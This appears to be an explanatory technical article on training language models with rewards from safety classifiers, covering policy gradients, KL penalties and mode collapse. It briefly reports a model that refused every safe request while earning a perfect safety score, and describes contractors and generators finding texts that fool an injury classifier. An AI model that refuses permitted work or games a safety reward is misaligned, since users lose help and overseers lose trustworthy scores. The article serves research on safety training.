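# Training language models against non-differentiable safety classifiers, and the risk of mode collapse

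## Background: a classifier as the judge of a language model's outputs

A safety classifier is a model or a set of rules that judges whether a text is safe, giving either a probability or a yes-or-no label. Developers put such classifiers between a language model and its users to block harmful outputs. They also train the language model on the classifier's scores so that it produces text the classifier rates as safe. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would change the final score, but this calculation usually isn't possible between a language model's weights and a classifier's score. The training also risks mode collapse, where the model keeps giving the same few safe answers although many others would have been just as good.

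### Outputs as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one, appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes as

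$$p_\theta(s_{1:T}\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{0:t-1}),$$

where $s_0$ is the prompt, $s_1,\ldots,s_T$ are the output tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights. For each prompt, then, the model amounts to a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and training shifts probability from some of them to others. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train by trial and score, supplies the usual names: the distribution under training is the *policy*, and the number that scores an output is the *reward*. The *base model* is the language model as it stood before training against the classifier.

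Many safety classifiers are language models too. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes its reward from a guard model, a language model that labels other texts. It divides the guard's probability for the token "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", which gives a number between 0 and 1. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the moderation model that OpenAI hosts returns one yes-or-no flag for the whole input, along with flags and scores for each category of harm. A developer can turn any such score into a label by choosing a threshold. An output is approved if the classifier labels it safe, whether or not the label is right, and the approval rate is the share of a model's sampled outputs that are approved.

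### Where the derivative stops

Suppose a developer wants to adjust the weights so that the safety score $s(y)$ of an output $y$ goes up. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, write the needed gradient with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta s(y)=\frac{\partial s}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}.$$

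The right-hand factor, the change in the text for a small change in the weights, does not exist because there are no intermediate values between one token and another. Nudging the weights might raise the probability that the next token is "knife" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one, such as "spoon".

In Qi and colleagues' work, sampling is the only step that blocks the gradient, because their judge, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, is a differentiable neural network. They use the gradient to find which weights matter most for safety. To get past the sampling step, they replace each sampled token with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. This method, called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, keeps the blend close to a single token at low temperatures. Because the judge and the language model have different vocabularies, they also need a matrix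 of zeros and ones to match the tokens the two share. In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) trains a model through the same kind of relaxation.

The left-hand factor, the change in the score for a small change in the text, can be unusable regardless of the other factor. A label produced by a threshold is constant on either side of the threshold, so its derivative is zero there and undefined at the threshold. A list of banned phrases has no useful derivative. A hosted service may run a differentiable network, but a developer who calls it receives only flags and scores, so has no gradients from it to use in training.

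The phrase "non-differentiable safety classifier" is therefore often imprecise. A neural classifier converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and every step from the embeddings to the probability is differentiable. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for people trying to fool a classifier, which used the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's embedding to highlight the words most likely to matter. The longer route from a generator's weights, through sampled tokens, to the score has no gradient. A developer who has the classifier's weights can use a differentiable approximation of the sampling step, but one who gets only a label has to use methods that need nothing else.

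There is one more subtlety. The *average* score over all the outputs a model might produce,

$$S(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(y),$$

for a prompt $x$, is differentiable in the weights even when $s$ is a bare 0 or 1, because the probabilities $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ vary smoothly. Nobody can sum over every possible text, but samples allow an estimate of the gradient, and policy-gradient methods rest on exactly this. A non-differentiable reward blocks backpropagation from the score to the weights. It does not leave training without a direction.

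### Entropy, KL divergence and mode collapse

The entropy of a distribution, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how spread out the distribution is. With natural logarithms, $\exp(H)$ reads as an effective number of outputs: a model that spreads its probability evenly over four outputs has an effective number of 4, and a model that always gives the same one has an effective number of 1. The KL divergence compares two distributions,

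$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

and is zero only when they are identical. Developers use it to track or limit how far a policy has moved from its base model.

In a toy example, a prompt has five possible outputs, A to E, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2. The classifier approves A, B, C and D and rejects E.

| | Base model | E removed | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
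| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.20 each | 0.25 each | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Probability of E | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Effective number of approved outputs | 4 | 4 | 1.18 |
| KL(policy ‖ base model) | 0 | 0.22 | 1.44 |

The middle policy is the base model conditioned on approval, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model. It has lost only the unsafe output. The right-hand policy also has a 100% approval rate, but it has mode collapse. The KL divergence would be infinite for both trained policies if its arguments were swapped, because the base model gives probability 0.2 to an output that neither of them produces.

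*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode collapse in similar terms, as a policy that concentrates on a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses alternatives that are equally valid. The last condition carries most of the weight. Entropy fell in both trained policies of the table, and in the middle one the fall was exactly what the developer wanted. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, make the distinction precise for mathematical problems, where a checker gives each output $Y$ a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. With $p_+$ for the share of successes and $p_-$ for the share of failures, the entropy splits exactly:

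$$H(Y)=H(R)+p_+\,H(Y\mid R=1)+p_-\,H(Y\mid R=0).$$

The algebra applies to any yes-or-no verdict that the output fully determines, including that of a safety classifier with a fixed threshold. For the base model above, it gives 1.61 = 0.50 + 0.8 × 1.39 + 0. Removing E eliminates the 0.50 of uncertainty about whether the output would pass and leaves the 1.39 of variety among approved outputs unchanged, whereas collapse reduces that variety.

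Training logs usually show a single entropy figure, averaged over tokens from successful and failed outputs together. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 with six different training objectives and found higher token entropy in failed outputs than in successful ones at the end of all twelve runs. Among questions with enough samples of both kinds, the difference was still statistically clear in ten of the twelve runs. Average entropy can therefore fall partly because the model fails less often, so a fall alone is poor evidence of collapse.

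Yu and colleagues also count modes by meaning, grouping solutions that use the same core strategy. Training that standardises the wording but keeps the strategies is therefore not collapse. By the same logic, a hundred rephrasings of one refusal would be one mode. A collapsed model can still produce the suppressed outputs, because a language model generally gives every output some probability. The collapsed policy in the table does this with B, C and D, but a user who asks a handful of times will probably never see them.

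Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the classifier's score rises while true safety or quality stops improving or falls. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports a case at OpenAI in which the first training run with human safety data produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation set but had a "perfect" safety score. The reward model, a network fitted to human rankings of outputs, scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers because its training data contained too few examples in which a needless refusal ranked low. After the team added such examples, a second model no longer refused everything. A model that refuses everything is presumably repetitive as well, so the two failures can occur together. But over-optimisation depends on an error in the score, and even an error-free classifier would approve both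 trained policies in the table. In mode collapse, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the reward improves and each output looks good when examined alone, so the loss of variety shows up only across many samples.

Mode collapse is different from "model collapse", the degradation that occurs when models train on text that earlier models generated. Model collapse doesn't require a reward or a classifier. It happens because rare kinds of text drop out of the generated samples, so the next model isn't trained on them, and more variety is lost with each generation.

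### From filtering to training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out in August 2021 to build a story generator that never describes someone getting injured. Given three sentences of fan fiction, the system had to write one more without introducing a new injury or worsening an old one. The team planned to first train a classifier to detect injuries, and sample continuations until one passed. Since repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, they would then train a single generator to behave like the filtered system, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward.

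Ziegler and colleagues published results for the classifier and the filter. The system discarded any continuation with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, which removed 50–60% of the proposals. This hardly reduced quality, as human raters preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An estimated 2 to 5 of every 100,000 accepted continuations contained an injury, compared with 2,400 of every 100,000 unfiltered ones, though the estimates for accepted continuations rest on two or three missed cases per classifier. The classifiers were much weaker under deliberate attack. With the highlighting tool, paid contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a text that fooled the most heavily trained version. This weakness would have mattered for the second step, because a generator rewarded for passing the classifier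 also searches for texts that score well, and the failure rate measured on the base model's outputs may not hold for it.

The team never carried out the second step, which they came to regard as mainly a way to save computation. They thought they could get most of that saving by training a generator to ordinary reliability and adding the classifier to it as an extra output. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that, in hindsight, a fine-tuned generator could have been the end product. That change and the others he proposed would basically have meant starting over.

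OpenAI has used classifier-like judgements in training. In the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, a fixed language model estimates the probability that statements such as "contains a short apology" are true of an output. The method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

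Redwood ran one small experiment with reinforcement learning. To train a language model to write adversarial examples, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded it for texts on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed. The algorithms they tried included PPO, which learns from scores alone and passes no gradient back through a classifier. The generated examples had low diversity, a problem the team called mode collapse. This is weak evidence, because they collected no rigorous data on the collapse and the task was not safe generation. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a policy stays more varied when it learns only from scores, because no gradient steers it straight to the outputs the classifier scores highest.

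## The distribution that the training objective asks for

The distribution of a trained policy's outputs depends on the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to increase, and on the procedure used to increase it. The first step is to work out which distribution would maximise the objective if the procedure worked perfectly. If that distribution is collapsed, better training only brings the policy closer to collapse, but if it is varied, any collapse has another cause.

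### Approval alone leaves a tie

The simplest objective is the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$, where $q$ is the policy's distribution over outputs on one prompt and $r(y)$ is the reward of output $y$. This is the average score $S(\theta)$ from the background section. With a yes-or-no classifier, $r$ is 1 or 0, so the average is the approval rate. Every distribution that puts all its probability on approved outputs reaches the maximum of 1. A model that answers every risky question with the same safe sentence scores 1, as does a model that draws on thousands of different safe answers, or any mixture of the two. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the objective as completely flat over this set of distributions.

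A reward that isn't a label can favour collapse. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) consider a reward with a single highest-scoring text and note that the best policy puts all its probability on that text. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and a flawed reward, since the optimum would still be a single text even if training sampled every possible text evenly and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A classifier's raw probability is usually a reward of this kind, because two different texts rarely get exactly the same score. With a label, the objective stops changing the policy once it no longer produces rejected outputs, and varied and repetitive safe behaviour are rewarded equally.

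Training can favour some solutions even when the objective is indifferent between them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They found that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends towards the solutions to the new task with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If this tendency were exact and the task were simply to win approval, training without any penalty would arrive at the filtered model, the fully approved distribution closest to the base model (proved below). But they studied how much a model forgets of its earlier skills, not how varied its approved outputs stay. The result therefore justifies only some optimism about the flat objective, because if a run does drift towards the one safe sentence, nothing in the expected reward reverses the drift.

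Lambert, in course slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes current practice as using a small fixed KL penalty or, in many recipes for tasks where a program can check the answer, none.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual way to break the tie is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model $a$. The objective becomes

$$J_\beta(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a),$$

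where the weight $\beta$ sets the price. Its optimum takes only a few lines of algebra. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J_\beta(q)=\sum_y q(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator $a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z_\beta=\sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives the *tilted distribution*

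$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective turns into

$$J_\beta(q)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $q=p_\beta$. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution. This is a different divergence from the one in the penalty, which is between the policy and the base model. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. In their view, the KL term lets the method keep a model's fluency and diversity, and the reward maximisation is almost incidental. RLHF Book's *Lecture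 10* adds that the equivalence holds only when the penalty is in the objective.

For a yes-or-no label the formula simplifies a lot. Let $A_1$ be the base model's approval rate and $A_0=1-A_1$. Then

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{1/\beta}}{A_0+A_1e^{1/\beta}}\ \text{ if approved},\qquad p_\beta(y)=\frac{a(y)}{A_0+A_1e^{1/\beta}}\ \text{ if rejected}.$$

Every approved output gets the same multiplier, so approved outputs keep their relative probabilities from the base model at every value of $\beta$. The variety among them (the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid R=1)$ in the earlier decomposition) therefore does not change. The penalty weight controls only how much probability stays on rejected outputs.

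As $\beta$ goes to 0, the rejected share goes to 0 too, and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model $p_*(y)=a(y)/A_1$ on the approved outputs. This can look odd, since at $\beta=0$ exactly the objective is flat and has no favourite. The explanation lies in an identity that Dymetman proves. For any policy $q$ that produces only approved outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*)+\log\frac{1}{A_1},$$

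because $a(y)=A_1p_*(y)$ on every approved output. The filtered model therefore pays the smallest penalty of all fully approved policies, and any other one falls short of it by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*)$. That shortfall is positive for every positive $\beta$, however small, and disappears only at zero.

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the tilted distribution shrinks to 0, but the reverse KL divergence is infinite for every positive $\beta$ because the tilted distribution always gives some probability to rejected outputs. Every ordinary language model does the same, so a developer can't use the filtered model as the target of a reverse-KL objective, since the divergence would be infinite for every candidate policy.

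### Five outputs, worked through

Dymetman uses a small example in which a prompt has five possible outputs with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the classifier approves the first three. The base approval rate is 50%, and the filtered model gives the approved outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With these numbers, the formula for the tilted distribution gives the following optimal policies.

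| Penalty weight β | Approved outputs | Each rejected output | Approval rate | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.13 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.455 | 0.18, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.00002 | 99.995% | 0.69 |
| Limit at 0 (filtered model) | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

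The effective number of approved outputs is 2.86 in every row. The last column gives the KL divergence in nats (natural-log units), which is $\log(1/0.5)=0.69$ at full approval. A policy that always produces the first output is further from the base model, at $\log(1/0.10)=2.30$ nats. At $\beta=0.1$ its penalised score is 0.77, compared with 0.93 for the filtered model. At $\beta=0.001$ the scores are 0.9977 and 0.9993, so the optimum is still the right one, but the filtered model's advantage has shrunk from 0.16 to 0.0016.

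The middle row also shows why $\beta$ is an awkward setting to reason about. Reaching 90% approval takes a $\beta$ of about 0.45 here, but 0.23 if the base model's approval rate is 10%, and if the base model is already at 90% it takes no training at all. Dymetman suggests choosing the approval rate and calculating $\beta$ from it, after estimating the base rate from a batch of samples:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{A_0}{A_1},$$

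where $\mu$ is the approval rate the developer wants. A related idea is older. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ until training hit it. For a label, the two settings amount to the same thing, because the approval rate, the KL cost and $\beta$ determine one another once the base rate is fixed. The base rate differs between prompts, though, and developers normally use one $\beta$ for all of them. At $\beta=0.1$, a prompt on which the base model wins approval once in a thousand tries ends up at about 96%, well short of the 99.995% in the table.

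The example also shows which policies the objective favours when the policy can't reach the optimum. One policy keeps the approved outputs in the filtered model's proportions but gives 7% of its probability to rejected ones. A second, narrower policy gives the approved outputs probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.88, and the rejected ones 0.01 each. The first is far closer to the filtered model, but the second has a higher approval rate, 98% against 93%. This adds 0.05 to the narrow policy's reward, while its extra KL divergence of 0.78 nats increases the penalty by $0.78\beta$, so it has the higher score for any $\beta$ below about 0.064. This doesn't matter if the policy can reach the tilted distribution, which scores higher than both. If it can't, a small $\beta$ favours a narrow policy, as happens in a small experiment by Dymetman with a model too simple to represent the filtered model.

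### Labels and probability scores

So far every approved output has had the same reward. For a general reward, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs under the tilted distribution. The sum $Z_\beta$ cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

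Probabilities in the target distribution depend exponentially on differences in reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, reportedly a commonly used value, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Safety classifiers produce much smaller gaps between texts that are both acceptable. Suppose the classifier scores one answer 0.99 and another 0.95. Most developers would accept both, and the difference may reflect only phrasing. If the reward is the raw score, the odds between the two shift in favour of the first by a factor of $e^{0.04/\beta}$, which is 1.5 at $\beta=0.1$, 55 at $\beta=0.01$ and about $2\times10^{17}$ at $\beta=0.001$.

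In the five-output example, suppose the first output scores 0.99, the second and third each score 0.95, and the two rejected outputs each score 0.05.

| Reward and penalty weight | First output | Second | Third | Effective number of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, β = 0.1 or less | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 2.86 |
| Raw score, β = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2.96 |
| Raw score, β = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
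| Raw score, β = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the raw score does no damage and makes the distribution slightly more even, because the output the classifier scores highest happens to be the one to which the base model gave the lowest probability. By $\beta=0.001$, the optimum has collapsed, even though its approval rate is perfect and the training procedure has no fault.

Replacing the score with a label gives all approved outputs the same reward, so the exponential amplifies only the difference between approved and rejected outputs. With a cut-off at 0.5, outputs scored 0.51 and 0.49 differ by a full point of reward. At $\beta=0.1$ that shifts their odds by a factor of about 22,000, whereas the raw scores would shift them by a factor of 1.2. This is mostly the intended effect for a safety classifier, but it makes the position of the threshold, and any errors close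 to it, matter more. The label also hides differences in risk among approved outputs. If the scores are accurate probabilities that an output is safe, an output scored 0.95 is five times as likely to be unsafe as one scored 0.99, and a developer may well want fewer outputs like it. Raising the threshold is one way to get that without ranking the outputs above it.

The reward can also be the logarithm of the score. In the Bayesian derivation of Korbak and colleagues, it can be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, with $\beta=1$. The optimum is then proportional to the base model multiplied by that probability. Relative to the base model, an answer scored 0.99 gets only 4% more weight than one scored 0.95, but 99 times as much as one scored 0.01. In the five-output example, however, about 5% of the probability stays on rejected outputs, and reducing that share requires a lower $\beta$,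 which magnifies the small differences again.

Much of the trouble comes from setting $\beta$ far smaller than necessary to enforce a label. If half the base model's outputs are approved, the rejected share at the optimum is already about two in a billion at $\beta=0.05$, the fixed value that Lambert reports for the training code open-instruct. At that setting, the probability of the 0.99 answer relative to the 0.95 answer rises by a factor of only 2.2. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

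### Imbalances inherited and imbalances created

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is a strong claim, and it covers two mechanisms that should be judged differently. The first is the exponential amplification of unequal rewards. The second applies when two good outputs have equal rewards. The ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is then the same as in the base model, so no choice of $\beta$ will make an output that the base model rarely produced more likely relative to the other.

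Under one definition, a distribution is multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability. If the base model is lopsided, the filtered model does not meet this definition. It does keep all of the base model's variety among approved outputs, so it would satisfy a developer who fears that training will destroy variety. The term "mode collapse" is therefore a little misleading for this second mechanism, because the objective preserves an imbalance that was already in the base model.

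Filtering can still do harm in safety training. For example, a base model might respond to a prompt with an unsafe answer 90% of the time, a stock refusal 9.9% of the time, and a safe, useful answer 0.1% of the time. If the classifier approves the last two, the filtered model refuses 99% of the time and gives the useful answer 1% of the time. Filtering keeps the base model's 99 to 1 ratio between them, so users now see almost nothing but the refusal. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the rewards, called MARA, that aims to give all good outputs similar probability, regardless of how likely they were under the base model.

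Their small simulations fit the theory well. In one, the base model gave one good output about seven times the probability of another, but the rarer output had a reward of 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. The ratio formula predicts that the preference flips at a $\beta$ of about 0.13, where its two terms balance, and the trained policy switched from the common output to the rare one between 0.15 and 0.10.

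The language-model experiment is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B was trained to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already favoured. The preference for 1 matches the theory, but with equal rewards the optimum should keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, not eliminate the rarer answer. Runs that settled on 2 even reversed the ratio. So unless the base model was already extremely lopsided, the objective explains why the runs usually settled on 1, but the complete loss of the other answer comes from something in the training process.

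### Turning the penalty around

A natural response is to blame the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", which suggests penalising $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,q)$ in place of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over. It concerns fitting a restricted model to a fixed target, and turning the penalty around changes the target. The new optimum, assuming that some output the base model can produce has the highest reward, is

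$$p_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,a(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence from any fixed target.

With a label, the forward penalty also gives every approved output the same multiplier. In the five-output example, the policy reaches 90% approval at $\beta=0.225$ under the forward penalty and $\beta=0.455$ under the reverse penalty, and the two resulting policies are identical. With raw scores, the forward penalty changes the odds less because it divides by a difference, whereas the reverse penalty exponentiates one. At $\beta=0.001$, the odds between the 0.99 and 0.95 answers shift by a factor of about 400 under the forward penalty, compared with $10^{17}$ under the reverse penalty. Even so, the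 forward penalty leaves 99% of the probability on one output.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *The Choice of Divergence*. They criticise the field's focus on reverse KL and present the choice of divergence as a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the formulas above give the same set of optimal policies for both directions of KL when rewards are right-or-wrong. Any gain from switching direction on such tasks presumably comes from how training behaves before it reaches the optimum, or from limits on what the model can represent.

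It is also sometimes unclear which penalty a run used. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies common implementations of the KL penalty that produce incorrect gradients, including the one in the pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. GX-Chen and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO may have been estimating the forward divergence when its designers intended the reverse.

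### Why a positive probability is little protection

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* to argue that their generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". They train the generator to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and a second model to spot them, both with a KL penalty. In an appendix, they derive the tilted distribution and observe that it is a product of positive numbers if the base model gives every output some probability, so every output keeps a probability above zero.

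The proof and the calculation by GX-Chen and colleagues are both correct, but they are about different properties. In the five-output example with raw scores and $\beta=0.001$, the second output has a probability of about $9\times10^{-18}$. That is above zero, as the theorem requires, but at a billion samples a second it would take more than three years on average to see that output once.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having nonzero probability and having a realistic chance of being sampled. Every text that the generation rules permit keeps some probability, but many correct texts have so little that no realistic number of samples will include them. The chance of seeing an output of probability $p$ at least once in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^n$, which stays small while $p$ is far below $1/n$. A useful test of variety therefore needs a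 probability threshold above zero or a stated number of samples.

Full support therefore can't serve as a test of mode collapse, because nearly every language model has it, whether or not it has collapsed. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates around the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero. The optimum stays varied when $\beta$ is large relative to the differences in reward among acceptable outputs.

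### The same optimum with or without gradients

The tilted distribution depends on the base model, the reward of each output and $\beta$, but not on the derivative of the reward. A policy-gradient method that sees only scores and a method that backpropagates through the classifier will therefore reach the same distribution if both succeed in maximising the same penalised objective. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, GX-Chen and colleagues write that where the objective induces collapse, it does so "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". The same formula implies that when the reward is a label, any optimiser that reaches the optimum keeps the base model's proportions among outputs with the same label, whether or not it used a gradient from the classifier.

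The two kinds of method often maximise different objectives. Backpropagation normally has to use the classifier's raw probability or some function of it, while a policy-gradient method works equally well with a label. If the label-trained policy turns out more varied, the reason at the optimum is that the label doesn't rank approved outputs against each other, not that the gradient is missing. If a developer feeds raw scores from a hosted classifier into a policy-gradient method with a very small $\beta$, the optimum is still collapsed, even though the reward is non-differentiable.

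## Policy gradients: learning from scores alone

A policy-gradient method estimates the gradient of the expected reward from sampled outputs, their scores and the probabilities that the language model gave them. A developer with full access to the classifier would want the same gradient, but this method estimates it without differentiating the classifier.

### How the reward's derivative drops out

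For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y).$$

Changing the weights changes how often the model produces a given text. It doesn't change the reward of that text, because a fixed classifier gives the same words the same score whichever weights produced them. So $r(y)$ is a constant in each term, and only the probability needs differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

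This is where the reward's derivative drops out. The sum still runs over every possible text, and to estimate it from samples each term has to carry the probability of its text as a weight. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, supplies that weight, since it means that $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

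To estimate the gradient of the expected reward, a developer can sample some outputs, multiply each reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and average the products. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true gradient. Statisticians call $\nabla\log p$ the score function, which is unrelated to the classifier's score. Backpropagation still calculates this gradient, but only inside the language model, where every step is differentiable.

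*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the estimator to the 1960s, when one early use was the design of stable nuclear reactors. The estimator needs only the final value of the reward, so it works with any kind of classifier.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

The simplest algorithm built on this identity is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After sampling an output $y$, it changes the weights by

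$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the classifier approves the output, the reward is 1 and the step makes that text more likely. If the classifier rejects it, the reward is 0 and nothing happens. Rejected outputs lose probability only because approved ones gain it.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward at the end multiplies every token's gradient equally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible for success or failure. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is dangerous, the whole answer gets one score, and training can isolate that sentence only by comparing the answer with many others.

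Practical versions subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and multiply by $r(y)-b$. This adds no bias, because the score function averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The output probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0, and a constant baseline $b$ adds nothing to the expected gradient. The baseline can depend on the prompt but not on the sampled output. When $b$ is between 0 and 1, a rejected output gets a negative multiplier, so the step pushes its probability down.

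An example with five outputs, A to E, shows the effect on noise. Each has probability 0.2, and the classifier rejects only E. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per output, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns these numbers into probabilities. The table gives the change to each number from a single sample, before multiplying by the step size.

| | No baseline | Baseline of 0.8 |
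|---|---|---|
| A sampled (approved) | A +0.80, each other output −0.20 | A +0.16, each other output −0.04 |
| E sampled (rejected) | No change | E −0.64, each other output +0.16 |
| Average over all samples | A to D +0.04 each, E −0.16 | A to D +0.04 each, E −0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Subtracting the average reward leaves the average step unchanged but cuts the variance to about a sixth. Sampling A also lowers the probabilities of B, C and D, although the classifier approves them too. These decreases cancel out on average, but may not in a particular run.

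### What a missing gradient changes

The expected reward has one gradient at any given setting of the weights, so a method that could backpropagate exactly through the sampling step and the classifier would estimate the same vector as policy gradients. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* compares the score-function estimator with the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the reward. Where both apply, both are unbiased, but they differ in variance. For text, the pathwise estimator needs a relaxation of the sampling step, so in practice it optimizes a slightly different objective. That difference comes from the approximation, not from a greater ability to find high rewards.

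With the same reward and KL penalty, the optimum is still the tilted distribution, whether or not that distribution is collapsed, but the policy gradient points toward it less reliably on any given batch.

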